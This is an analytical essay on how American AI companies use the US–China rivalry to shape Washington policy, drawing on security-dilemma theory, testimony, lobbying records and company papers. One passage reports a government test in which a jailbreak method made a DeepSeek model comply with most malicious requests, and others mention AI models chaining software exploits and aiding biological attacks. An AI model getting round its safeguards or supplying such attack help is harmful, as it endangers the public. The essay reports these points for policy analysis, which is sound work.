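# How AI companies use United States–China rivalry to shape American policy

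## Security dilemmas, company rivalry and how firms address the US government

On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI training-data company Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling the new president that "America must win the AI war". A code in the advertisement linked to a letter with five requests. Wang told Albergotti (2025), in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*, that the incoming administration was "listening".

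In the letter, which Scale AI published on its website, Wang wrote that Chinese models had been more than a year behind in 2023 but no longer were. He criticized the government for spending roughly 90 percent of its AI money on algorithms, when the leading companies spent about 60 percent on computing power and 30 percent on data, and he offered Scale as "a partner". Scale sells data, so it stood to gain from this advice, though the advice may still have been sound. The same difficulty arises across this subject, because warnings can be true and also benefit the people who give them.

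Wang was making what can be called the China argument, the claim that the United States should adopt or reject some policy because China would otherwise win in AI. American AI companies have routinely made this argument to Congress, the White House and voters since 2023. Politicians use it just as freely, to support opposing policies. In Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*, Republicans cite the race as a reason for lighter regulation and faster permits, while Democrat Gregory Meeks cites it as a reason for tighter export controls, the government limits on selling advanced AI chips abroad. Republican congressman Blake Moore complained in January 2026 that the phrase had become "commonplace" and asked what strategies lay behind it.

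The companies are in different businesses. OpenAI sells ChatGPT and access to the GPT models behind it. Anthropic sells its Claude models, largely to businesses. Google and Meta both build AI models but earn most of their money from advertising, Meta through Facebook and Instagram. Google's models are called Gemini. Microsoft sells software and cloud computing, and has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Nvidia designs the chips that much of the industry uses. Scale AI supplies training data to AI developers and the Department of Defense, and Palantir sells data-analysis and AI software to armies and government agencies. Andreessen Horowitz is a venture capital firm that has invested in many AI start-ups.

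So their interests diverge, and the China argument stretches to fit. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants tighter export controls because China "could surpass us economically and militarily", while Nvidia has called such controls "misguided" and holds that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. (Transformer, an AI news outlet, discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic.)

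### What a security dilemma is

Some critics fear that talk of US–China rivalry could help bring about the contest it describes. Their fear rests on the security dilemma, an old idea in international relations that the political scientist John Herz named in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Herz described groups that live side by side with no higher authority over them. Each fears attack and gathers power, which makes the others less secure. They prepare for the worst in turn, and a "vicious circle" begins even if nobody wants a war. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) wrote that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe.

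A security dilemma can operate even when the threat is partly real, as it did between Britain and Germany before 1914. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet that large could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany started building a powerful navy, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis judges Grey half right. The German navy did threaten Britain, but the British often overlooked what the Germans knew, that the British fleet also threatened German colonies and trade.

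Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* describes how the security dilemma can lead states with "fundamentally compatible goals" into competition and war. If one state is instead bent on conquest, the right response is to arm against it, and reassurance is a mistake. Jervis thought the British made that mistake with Hitler, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War. The right policy therefore depends on the other side's aims, which its weapons alone may not reveal.

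The term "arms race" is narrower than "security dilemma". In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, in which military spending in two or more rival nations simultaneously grows by more than 10 percent a year, compared with a usual 4 to 5 percent. Scharre found that AI did not meet this definition. The estimate he used, now out of date, put American defence research on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget. Wallace also excluded growth caused by domestic forces outside the rivalry, so a build-up that resulted from contractors' lobbying would not count as an arms race. It could still contribute to a security dilemma, because the other state has to deal with the build-up whatever caused it. Jervis noted briefly that where a military-industrial complex makes arms attractive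 for their own sake, even states satisfied with the status quo will find it especially hard to cooperate.

Scholars disagree about how common the dilemma is. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers always face it and that it almost invariably makes them compete. If so, companies could aggravate a Sino-American dilemma but could hardly create one. Jervis says its severity varies with geography, technology and what leaders believe about each other. Companies can try to influence those beliefs.

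### Why firms are not states, and how their rivalry could still matter

AI companies do fear being overtaken. In June 2025 Fortune (2025) described Meta's new "superintelligence" laboratory, which Meta had chosen Wang to run, as a bid for relevance in a "fierce AI battle" with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But market rivalry lacks the condition Herz began with, because firms have a government over them. Courts enforce their contracts, and a legislature can bind them all to the same rule at once, so no firm loses ground to the others by obeying. Scharre's example in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* is the stock market, where regulators halt trading automatically when prices move too fast, a power that no one has over states.

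Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that even a firm whose product the military wants is subject to higher authority. As Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) recounts, the Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. In August 2026 a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic. On 25 September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, but the August ruling remained in effect, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case. Although the dispute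 is bitter, both sides are taking it to judges, which Washington and Beijing cannot do with theirs.

The two kinds of competition might still connect. A coupling, as the word is used here, is a link through which competition between firms changes how states compete, or the reverse. The coupling claim runs as a chain:

1. A firm under pressure from its rivals tells officials that China will win unless they act.
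2. The government relaxes rules, gives the industry support, or restricts China.
3. Beijing responds.
4. The firm points to the response as proof that its warning was right, and the round begins again.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the AI-governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that the existing race to AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) is mostly between American companies. A company in that race gains from anything that speeds it up, and competition with China gives it a respectable reason to ask the government for help.

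The third link requires Beijing to treat the actions of American companies as actions of the American state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives reasons to expect this. The Pentagon already has contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI and others, and these ties may grow closer. Even if they stay loose, rivals may believe they are close. DeepMind, a London company owned by Google's parent, built AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Afterwards, Chinese military researchers consistently connected DeepMind's abilities with American state power.

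Jervis describes how leaders who are sure of their own peaceful intentions assume that the other side knows of them too, so they take any objection as evidence of guilt. When senators asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson in 1949 whether a peaceful nation had reason to fear the new NATO treaty, he answered with a proverb, "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." An American official who regards chip controls as self-defence can likewise take a Chinese crash programme to develop chips as evidence of guilt.

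This shows that each step in the chain is possible, but not that the whole chain has occurred. If any one step did not happen, the chain fails. Officials might have acted without prompting from companies, and Beijing might be doing what it would have done anyway. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they want Washington to avoid provoking a race. That advice makes sense only if American conduct can change Chinese conduct, which is the hardest step to observe.

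### How companies reach the government

The earlier links are better documented, though unevenly, and testimony provides the best record. When Wang appeared before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in April 2025, he filed a public written statement on what the country must do "to stay ahead of China" (Wang 2025, *Statement by Alexandr Wang*). Transcripts also record the order in which people spoke. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses frequently invoked competition between countries. It also found that they were the first to tie unfettered AI development to American values, and that several senators then took up the idea.

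Companies' replies to government requests for information are good evidence of what they asked for, though they don't show whether the requests influenced anyone in government. An agency planning a policy invites comments and usually publishes them, dated and signed, as the White House did before its AI Action Plan of July 2025. OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times in its reply, by Transformer's count. Scale AI wrote in its recommendations for the plan that other countries might soon have to choose between Western and Chinese technology.

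Lobbyists must file regular reports naming their clients, the sums involved and the bills they worked on. They need not disclose what they said, and the reports don't record friendships between executives and lawmakers. Scale spent over $1 million on federal lobbying in a single year, according to Semafor, which also reported that Wang had twice briefed the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party and that its chairman, Mike Gallagher, considered him a real friend.

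In August 2025 Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz launched a super PAC called Leading the Future. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it may not coordinate that spending with candidates and must report its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission. Leading the Future had raised over $100 million well before the November 2026 midterms. Transformer reports that the group's stated targets include policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

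When companies lobby through trade associations and advocacy groups, their own role is harder to see. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has opposed stronger export controls in its own name, so a reader of its filings cannot tell which members pushed hardest. Advertising campaigns obscure a company's role further, because it can take press reporting to find out who paid for them. The American Edge Project, which ran Facebook and television advertisements about the race with China, receives money from Meta. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website urging Californians to stop SB 1047, a state bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models. According to the website, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

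More recently, executives have addressed the public and the government together through essays and open letters. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes a run of them in July 2026, around the time Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone could download and modify, reached frontier level (the level of the most capable general-purpose models). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a federally overseen body to test models before release. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued for keeping American models open, and got Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter on "American AI Leadership". Signed statements like these are easy to attribute, and they show how much companies' proposals differ even when they face the same Chinese advance.

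### Three views of the practice

One view is that the companies are describing a real contest and are right to raise it. Stephan Lang, a former US ambassador for information policy, told Roll Call that leading in AI is essential to the country's strategic interests. Albergotti acknowledges that critics see proposals like Wang's as self-interested hype, but calls that view "a huge mistake".

A second view is that companies use the contest to escape rules and win support. Those who hold it often accuse the companies of threat inflation, presenting a danger as larger or more certain than the evidence supports. They can cite a 2017 episode, which Transformer takes from *The New Yorker*, in which Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that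 it was "just being used as a sales pitch". Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, thinks policymakers have accepted this pitch, and uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the resulting belief that removing safety oversight will bring security through dominance in AI.

The third view is that government led and companies followed. Senator Ted Cruz was warning against ceding AI leadership to China in 2016, six years before ChatGPT. More recently, Lawfare quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth saying that military AI "is going to be a race" in which "speed wins". Officials who already think this way need little persuading, and companies that want their money or goodwill have good reason to echo them.

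The views overlap. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition "is real" and that the race narrative is also "used to unlock" policies that deserve judgment on their own merits. But the views differ on points that evidence can test. The first holds only if China is pursuing something like the same goal and American rules put American companies at a real disadvantage in the race. If the second is right, what a company says about China should follow from what it sells, so a company that asked for limits on itself would be hard to explain. Distinguishing the second from the third requires knowing who made the argument first and whether any law or export rule changed because a company made it. The coupling claim depends on how far Beijing's AI policy is a response to Washington and how far it follows plans of its own.

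## The case that the contest is real and companies are right to raise it

People who hold this view seldom set it out in steps, but their best-known statements share four premises:

1. Advanced AI gives military and economic power to the country that has it.
2. A lead in AI may be hard to reverse.
3. The Chinese state would misuse that power.
4. AI companies see what the technology can do before anyone else, so they have a duty to warn.

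If all four premises are true, the United States should try to stay ahead of China, and a company would be wrong to keep quiet about the danger. They don't settle how to stay ahead, and people who accept them disagree about it.

### The four premises

Amodei (2023) made most of this argument to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that July, in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*. He expected to be asked why Anthropic was building AI if it was as dangerous as he believed. One of his reasons was that if Americans gave up the technology, adversaries with other values would inherit its "power, risks, and moral dilemmas".

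Amodei also told the senators that they could roughly measure AI progress by multiplying the number of chips used to train a model by the speed of those chips and the efficiency of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was doubling every year. Combined, those rates amount to roughly sixfold to twentyfold growth a year. He thought that within two or three years AI might become so much better at science and engineering that it would change the balance of power between nations.

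Alexandr Wang made the military case to a House Armed Services subcommittee the same month. According to TIME, he told members that whichever country brings new technology into "war-fighting" fastest "wins". He said China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, and called AI "China's Apollo project".

Better support for the premise about power came in April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and chain them together without human help. The next month, Anthropic reported in *2028* (2026), a paper on AI leadership, that the web browser Firefox had fixed more security bugs in a month with the model than in all of 2025. The company argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to attack American infrastructure. It adds that the Chinese military already uses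 models from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Better technology does not decide every war, as the United States found in Vietnam and Afghanistan, but a tool that finds ways into other people's computers is plainly worth having and worth keeping from a rival.

It is harder to show that a lead would last. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bold case for this in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay of June 2024. In its China chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage". According to an unofficial *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expects AI to be able to do any remote job by about 2027, including AI research. That would speed up research so much that vastly superhuman systems would follow about a year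 later and accelerate every branch of science and technology. On this schedule, a lead of a few months might be decisive, because only one country would have superintelligence during that time.

Amodei was more tentative in his October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. His "current guess" was an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies secures its own chip supply, builds AI quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use its AI to gain military superiority and would share the benefits of AI with a growing number of countries that supported it, until even its worst adversaries were better off accepting the same bargain than competing. Amodei acknowledged that the advantage might be temporary, but he hoped democracies could make it last, in what he called an "eternal 1991".

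He meant the plan as protection against authoritarian states. But an official in Beijing who read it would see a leading American executive proposing to isolate China's government and then offer it terms, and would have some reason to hurry.

Being ahead in AI gives a country a permanent advantage only if it helps that country improve faster. If AI in both countries improves tenfold a year, the one that starts eight months behind stays eight months behind and eventually gets everything the leader has. Anthropic's paper *2028* describes how a lead could speed up progress: companies with more computing power can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and their better models then help build the next ones. The paper cites an analysis that put the output of the Chinese chip designer Huawei, measured in total computing power, at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic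 thinks American models could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 if Washington acts.

There is strong evidence that the Chinese state misuses technology at home. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. It argues that authoritarian governments have so far needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, which has limited how far they could go, and that powerful AI may remove that limit. Mike Gallagher, who chaired Wang's hearing, had reached a similar conclusion by 2023. WisPolitics reported that he was convinced the Chinese Communist Party would "likely use that technology for evil" and export its surveillance state.

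Sam Altman wrote in *The Washington Post* in July 2024 that authoritarian governments with a lead in AI would build new cyberweapons and make American companies hand over user data. He saw a choice between a democratic future and an authoritarian one, with "no third option" (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI' will defeat 'authoritarian AI'*).

That forecast goes well beyond the record in Xinjiang. It is also unclear how much an American lead would help people there, because an older model may be good enough to surveil them. Democratic governments might misuse AI too, as Anthropic evidently feared when it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, but the premise requires only that Beijing would be worse.

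Anthropic also worries that Chinese labs are careless about safety. It says only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. When a US government testing centre tried a common method of getting round a model's safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

The duty to warn rests on what companies can see from their position. Amodei told the senators that being at the frontier let Anthropic "see ahead and warn about risks". After six months' work with biosecurity experts, for example, the company had found that AI could supply, though unreliably, some of the specialist knowledge that a biological attack requires and that textbooks lack. Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would supply all of it in two or three years. He also suspected that similar misuse was possible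 in cyberattacks, which proved correct when Mythos Preview appeared two years and nine months later.

Others describe the duty more broadly. Altman wrote that nations and technologists with a lead "have a responsibility" to choose the democratic path. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said AI companies have a responsibility to put America's national security first. Aschenbrenner, quoted in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), thought "perhaps a few hundred people in the world" realized what was coming.

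AI companies see the technology early, but they have no obvious advantage over the government in knowing what Beijing intends to do with it. They are better placed to observe distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, because it happens on their own systems. In *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, Seth (2026) quotes Chhabra as saying that Anthropic was shutting down millions of accounts a week that helped Chinese labs with distillation.

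### The same premises, different policies

Altman, Aschenbrenner and Wang mostly wanted the government to protect the industry and help it build. In the extracts that Axios (2024) printed, Altman asked for better security against the theft of trained models, far more data centres and power plants, and clear rules on chip exports and foreign investment. He also suggested an international body for AI, perhaps like the one that inspects nuclear facilities.

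Aschenbrenner warned that American labs would leak crucial breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. He expected superintelligence to become the country's most important defence project, and according to Transformer he called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy. Wang, whose advice was narrower, criticized how the Pentagon collected its data and told members that "data is the ammunition in an AI war", Gizmodo reports.

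None of these proposals would have required an American company to show that its models were safe. The Center for AI Policy, a group that campaigned for safety laws, made that complaint in *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* on the day Altman's article appeared. It agreed with him about cybersecurity and export controls but called those measures insufficient on their own.

In his Senate testimony, Amodei said he wanted the government both to secure the supply chain, from chipmaking machines to the finished models on companies' servers, and to make new models pass safety tests before release. He told the senators that such tests might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this might be necessary. He argued that securing the supply chain would hold rivals back, giving America "breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies" without losing its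 lead.

Anthropic uses a version of this argument in *2028*, saying that in a neck-and-neck race companies would release models too soon and governments would be afraid to regulate. In the paper, it requests tighter chip controls, action against distillation, and support for exports of American AI, but no new safety rules at home. But Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* reports that in the same week both Anthropic and OpenAI backed an Illinois bill requiring safety reports from AI labs. Shepard and Eastland's *Anthropic's Amodei rejects open model ban, calls for testing* reports that two months later Amodei again asked for measures to slow China together with mandatory tests for every model.

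The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen drew the opposite conclusion. In "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay against safety regulation, he called a Chinese victory "the single greatest risk of AI". If he is right, anything that slows American companies is dangerous, including the tests Amodei wanted. The official record of Wang's hearing, the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine*, reprints Andreessen's essay alongside one by Wang, so Congress received both kinds of advice in the same month.

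Members of the House China committee later heard the disagreement. In Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*, Representative Dusty Johnson called safety and speed "conflicting values". Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank, feared that the country would tie itself "in knots" worrying about what might go wrong. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought having no federal rules was the greater danger, because Congress would rush into extreme ones after an accident. They disagreed about whether rules slow AI development, and a person can accept all four premises and answer either way.

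A company can believe the contest is real and still support working with Beijing. Anthropic favours safety talks with Chinese experts, though it thinks they would go best from a position of strength. Less than two years after Altman wrote that there was no third option, his colleague Chris Lehane proposed a global system for governing AI in which China might take part.

### Two objections

Nearly everyone making these arguments stood to gain from them. Scale AI had won a Pentagon contract worth about $250 million the year before Wang told Congress that the military must fix its data. Lawfare noted at the time that Aschenbrenner was using his thesis to raise an investment fund, which Transformer later put at more than $1.5 billion. Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs it wants to restrain.

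None of this bears on whether AI confers power, whether a lead would last, or how the Chinese state behaves. Surveillance in Xinjiang is real no matter who raises it. Aschenbrenner's fund even counts slightly in his favour, since it suggests he believed his own forecast.

The profit motive does weaken the fourth premise, about companies' duty to warn. The public has to take a company's word for things outsiders can't easily check, such as what an unreleased model can do, and a company that benefits from alarm can report its alarming findings and leave out the others without lying. Its warnings are more credible when other sources confirm them. In July 2026 Chhabra put the American lead at six to nine months, which fits a Commerce Department analysis, reported by Axios that May, that placed DeepSeek's leading model about eight months behind. His further claim, that the lead could have been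 12 to 18 months without distillation, is much harder to test. A company is also more persuasive when it asks for or does something that would cost it money, as Amodei did when he requested tests that might slow his own company, and as Anthropic did in September 2025 when it decided to stop selling to Chinese-owned firms anywhere in the world.

A more serious objection, which bears on the second premise that a lead may be hard to reverse, is that these writers assume a decisive lead without showing that one is possible. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a ChinAI newsletter essay on *2028*, compares Anthropic's confidence to religious dogma, an "infallible faith in a set of unquestioned beliefs". That is too harsh, because Anthropic does offer a mechanism and figures. But the figures raise doubts about a decisive lead. If Huawei makes 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia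 and Chinese models are still only six to nine months behind, an enormous advantage in chips has so far produced a modest one in models.

Anthropic's explanation is that Chinese labs smuggle chips, use data centres abroad and distil American models, and it may well be right. If so, a lasting lead in AI depends on governments stopping leaks that they have not yet managed to stop. Anthropic also says that Chinese labs use American models to speed up their own research, so some of the feedback that should favour the leader also helps the follower. The company dislikes the word "race" because it wrongly suggests a finish line. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, and that did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Aschenbrenner would answer that no earlier weapon could speed up the invention of the next. The comparison with the bomb fails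 if AI research takes off as abruptly as he expected, and his case depends on its doing so.

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the entente strategy "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's ethics or geopolitics. Amodei's own testimony gives one reason to worry that Tegmark is right, because it mentions "the current difficulty of controlling AI systems", and a country gains little by being first to a system it cannot control.

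Even a lead that isn't decisive is a good reason to guard the labs and perhaps to restrict chips, because having a model like Mythos Preview some months before a hostile government does gives companies time to repair their software. But such a lead does little to justify skipping safety tests. Andreessen's case against regulation depends on a country that falls behind never recovering. If it can recover, a delay for testing only shortens a temporary lead.

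## The case that companies use the contest to escape rules and win support

Critics of the companies can accept that AI is powerful and that Beijing would misuse it. They object that the companies' arguments about China so often support policies that benefit the companies. AI has changed a great deal over the past decade, but American technology companies and their lobbyists have given much the same advice throughout. They have cited China as a reason to keep Facebook intact, to reject a national privacy law, to do without safety tests and to spend more public money on AI.

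The critics have to show that companies press the China argument harder than the facts warrant, and that they do so because it gets them things they want. Their case does not depend on anyone lying. Rendall and colleagues think that some advocates probably believe what they say about China, while others may be inflating the threat on purpose.

### Altman in 2017 and Zuckerberg in 2018

Altman's 2017 warning to intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" is the most damaging early case because the claim was so specific. The original Manhattan Project was the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, whereas China's State Council publicly announced a plan in 2017 to become a world leader in AI by 2030. China could also have had a secret programme, but the official who dismissed the warning as a sales pitch was in a better position than Altman to find out.

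Transformer's account rests on that one official's opinion. If the official was right, Altman exaggerated a foreign threat while asking for public money, and at least one person he hoped to convince recognized the exaggeration. Rendall and colleagues note that a congressional commission on China still used the same comparison in 2024, when it recommended an American "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI.

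Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), was worried about regulation when he testified to the Senate in April 2018. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users, and senators were considering what to do about the company. According to Transformer, Zuckerberg told them that Chinese technology companies were "a real strategic and competitive threat". If the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, he said, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Two years earlier, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square to court the Chinese government.

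An Associated Press photographer photographed the notes Zuckerberg brought when he testified. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, quotes his prepared answer to a question about breaking up Facebook: "US tech companies key asset for America; break up strengthens Chinese companies." The notes show that he planned to cite China if asked about his company's size, which had little to do with the privacy scandal that brought him there. He may well have believed the argument, and in an August 2026 essay that Rendall and colleagues quote, he was still calling for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

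### Antitrust, privacy and public money

The AI Now Institute traced the argument through three areas of policy in a 2023 analysis. The first was antitrust. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, Zuckerberg's deputy, said that people who worried about the power of American technology companies should remember the Chinese ones, which "are not going to be broken up". Two years later Congress was considering several bills to curb the largest platforms. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, argued in a paper that the bills threatened national security. One bill would have made companies share data with other organizations, including foreign ones. Another would have restricted acquisitions by American companies but not by their foreign rivals. Twelve former senior defence officials then signed a letter making a similar case, and *Politico*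 found that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or linked to the big technology companies.

The point about acquisitions is partly fair, since a law that binds only one country's companies can put them at a disadvantage. But China was getting tougher on its own giants at the time. It fined Alibaba and Tencent rather than breaking them up, so Sandberg was literally right, but Beijing plainly did not think its national champions needed protection from regulators. The Biden administration also rejected the argument, saying in its July 2021 order on competition that the answer to foreign monopolies was "not the tolerance of domestic monopolization".

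A vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce objected in 2022 to a proposed national privacy law, partly because the country was in "a global race with China to lead the world in AI". The reasoning is that AI learns from data, and that Chinese companies can take as much as they like. The AI Now Institute thinks the second part is wrong. The Chinese state watches its citizens closely, but Chinese companies face a growing body of data-protection law, though enforcement is uncertain. Chinese consumers have also resisted facial recognition in public spaces and residential areas.

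The institute calls the race with China "perhaps the single most productive argument" for public support of AI and related technologies such as semiconductors. The argument began partly as a complaint about the big companies. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, warned in its 2021 report that concentration in the industry threatened American competitiveness. A few companies were hiring away the talent, and start-ups could not afford the computing power. Officials then designed a national resource to give researchers access to computing and data. But the plan relied on partnerships with private companies, so the institute expected the government to end up renting equipment from the firms whose dominance the plan was meant to reduce.

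The commission closed in October 2021. That month, Schmidt and a colleague continued its work through a privately funded group, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which favoured "non-regulatory approaches to governance" for AI. In the institute's view, this turned an occasional talking point into a permanent one in Washington.

Companies' attitudes to regulation have since changed with the politics. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* says that Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", and that within fifteen months he was lobbying against what the institute considers a minor safety provision. By May 2025, as Abiri records, he was urging senators to adopt "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Altman may have had honest reasons for changing his mind, but his new position was also less expensive for OpenAI.

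### "A race needs at least two competitors"

In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that describing AI development as a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They also thought this rhetoric reflected real competition, since China had announced ambitious goals and companies were competing for a small pool of researchers.

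By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh was much more critical. His paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction", which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes at length, distinguishes a strong story about the race from a weaker one. In the strong story, which is much like Aschenbrenner's, whichever country gets to superintelligence first gains a lasting advantage. In the weaker story, AI is an important but ordinary technology in which a country should try not to fall behind. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that the strong story could come true one day, but he denies that China has been running that race. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," he writes, and he finds the strong story almost exclusively in the West. He says many of its promoters stand to gain from it through investments, looser rules or influence.

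He also points out that the two stories can justify some of the same actions. A senator who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy may still vote to help American companies stay ahead, so a policy built on the strong story can pass even if few people believe that story. He expects this to make international agreements fragile, and asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if decision-makers had held vastly different ideas of what the bombs could do.

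Evidence about American lobbyists can't show that the race is a fiction, because that is a claim about Beijing. But the charge that companies use the race to escape rules and win support could still be true if the race is real, since people can exaggerate a real race as easily as an imaginary one.

The fullest account of the lobbying is "When the Chips Are Down" (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. It covers 2017 to the spring of 2026 and uses newspaper advertisements, white papers, congressional testimony, company submissions and press reports. In her article for Transformer, which draws largely on the paper, Liu describes different groups using the same story under different presidents. Under Joe Biden, Schmidt's circle, Anthropic and several research centres helped shape a policy of holding China back. Under Trump, people from the industry took senior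 posts and favoured lighter rules and selling American technology abroad. Michael Kratsios came to the White House from Scale AI, and Sriram Krishnan from Andreessen Horowitz.

Defence companies did well under both approaches. The Pentagon's budget request for AI more than doubled between 2021 and 2024. Palantir, whose chief executive Alex Karp has warned that either America or its adversaries will "own AI", won contracts worth up to $10 billion. But the lobbying may not be the reason for this money. Defense Secretary Mark Esper was already citing China's ambitions in 2019 when he asked technology companies to help the military with AI.

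Some people who know Washington say the argument changes minds. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, told Liu it was an "open secret" that attaching the word China to anything gets it done. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* reports Marc Andreessen as saying that policymakers who favour regulating AI come to agree with him when he brings up China. Hashim told the same outlet that experienced lobbyists talk about China "because it works". Andreessen has reason to exaggerate his influence, and lobbyists copy each other. Still, Meta spent more than $85 million on the American Edge Project, whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation", so the company very likely thought the message was useful.

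### Why exaggeration might pay

Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying to past cases in which well-informed groups with a narrow interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats. They cite the political scientist Jack Snyder, who tried to explain in *Myths of Empire* (1991) why great powers so often arm and expand until other countries unite against them out of fear. Snyder found much of the answer in domestic politics. A shipbuilder gains a lot from a naval build-up, while millions of taxpayers each bear a little of the cost, so only the shipbuilder organizes. The shipbuilder also knows more about navies than the taxpayers do, so it can more easily present a large order for ships as necessary for national survival.

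One group usually can't run a country's foreign policy alone, so these groups trade support. One of Snyder's main examples is Germany before 1914. Heavy industry and the navy got a battle fleet, landowners got tariffs on imported grain, and the army got its plans for a quick offensive war. The fleet that alarmed Sir Edward Grey helped turn Britain against Germany, and the tariffs helped turn Russia against it. Germany ended up with more enemies than any member of the coalition had wanted. Snyder added that leaders may come to believe the stories they spread, or find that the public believes those stories and won't let them back down.

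If that is right, it matters less whether today's executives are sincere. It also suggests looking for trades. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had something for nearly everyone: fewer regulations for companies that build models, faster approval for data centres, and more government buying for companies that sell to the Pentagon. A bargain of the kind Snyder described could have produced this plan, but so could a government that wanted all these things for its own reasons, and only evidence of the bargaining itself could show which did. The companies' disagreements also fit Snyder's account badly. The German groups he described gave each other what they wanted, whereas Anthropic and Nvidia want opposite policies on chips and argue about it in public. Snyder thought open debate of that kind helps protect democracies from such myths.

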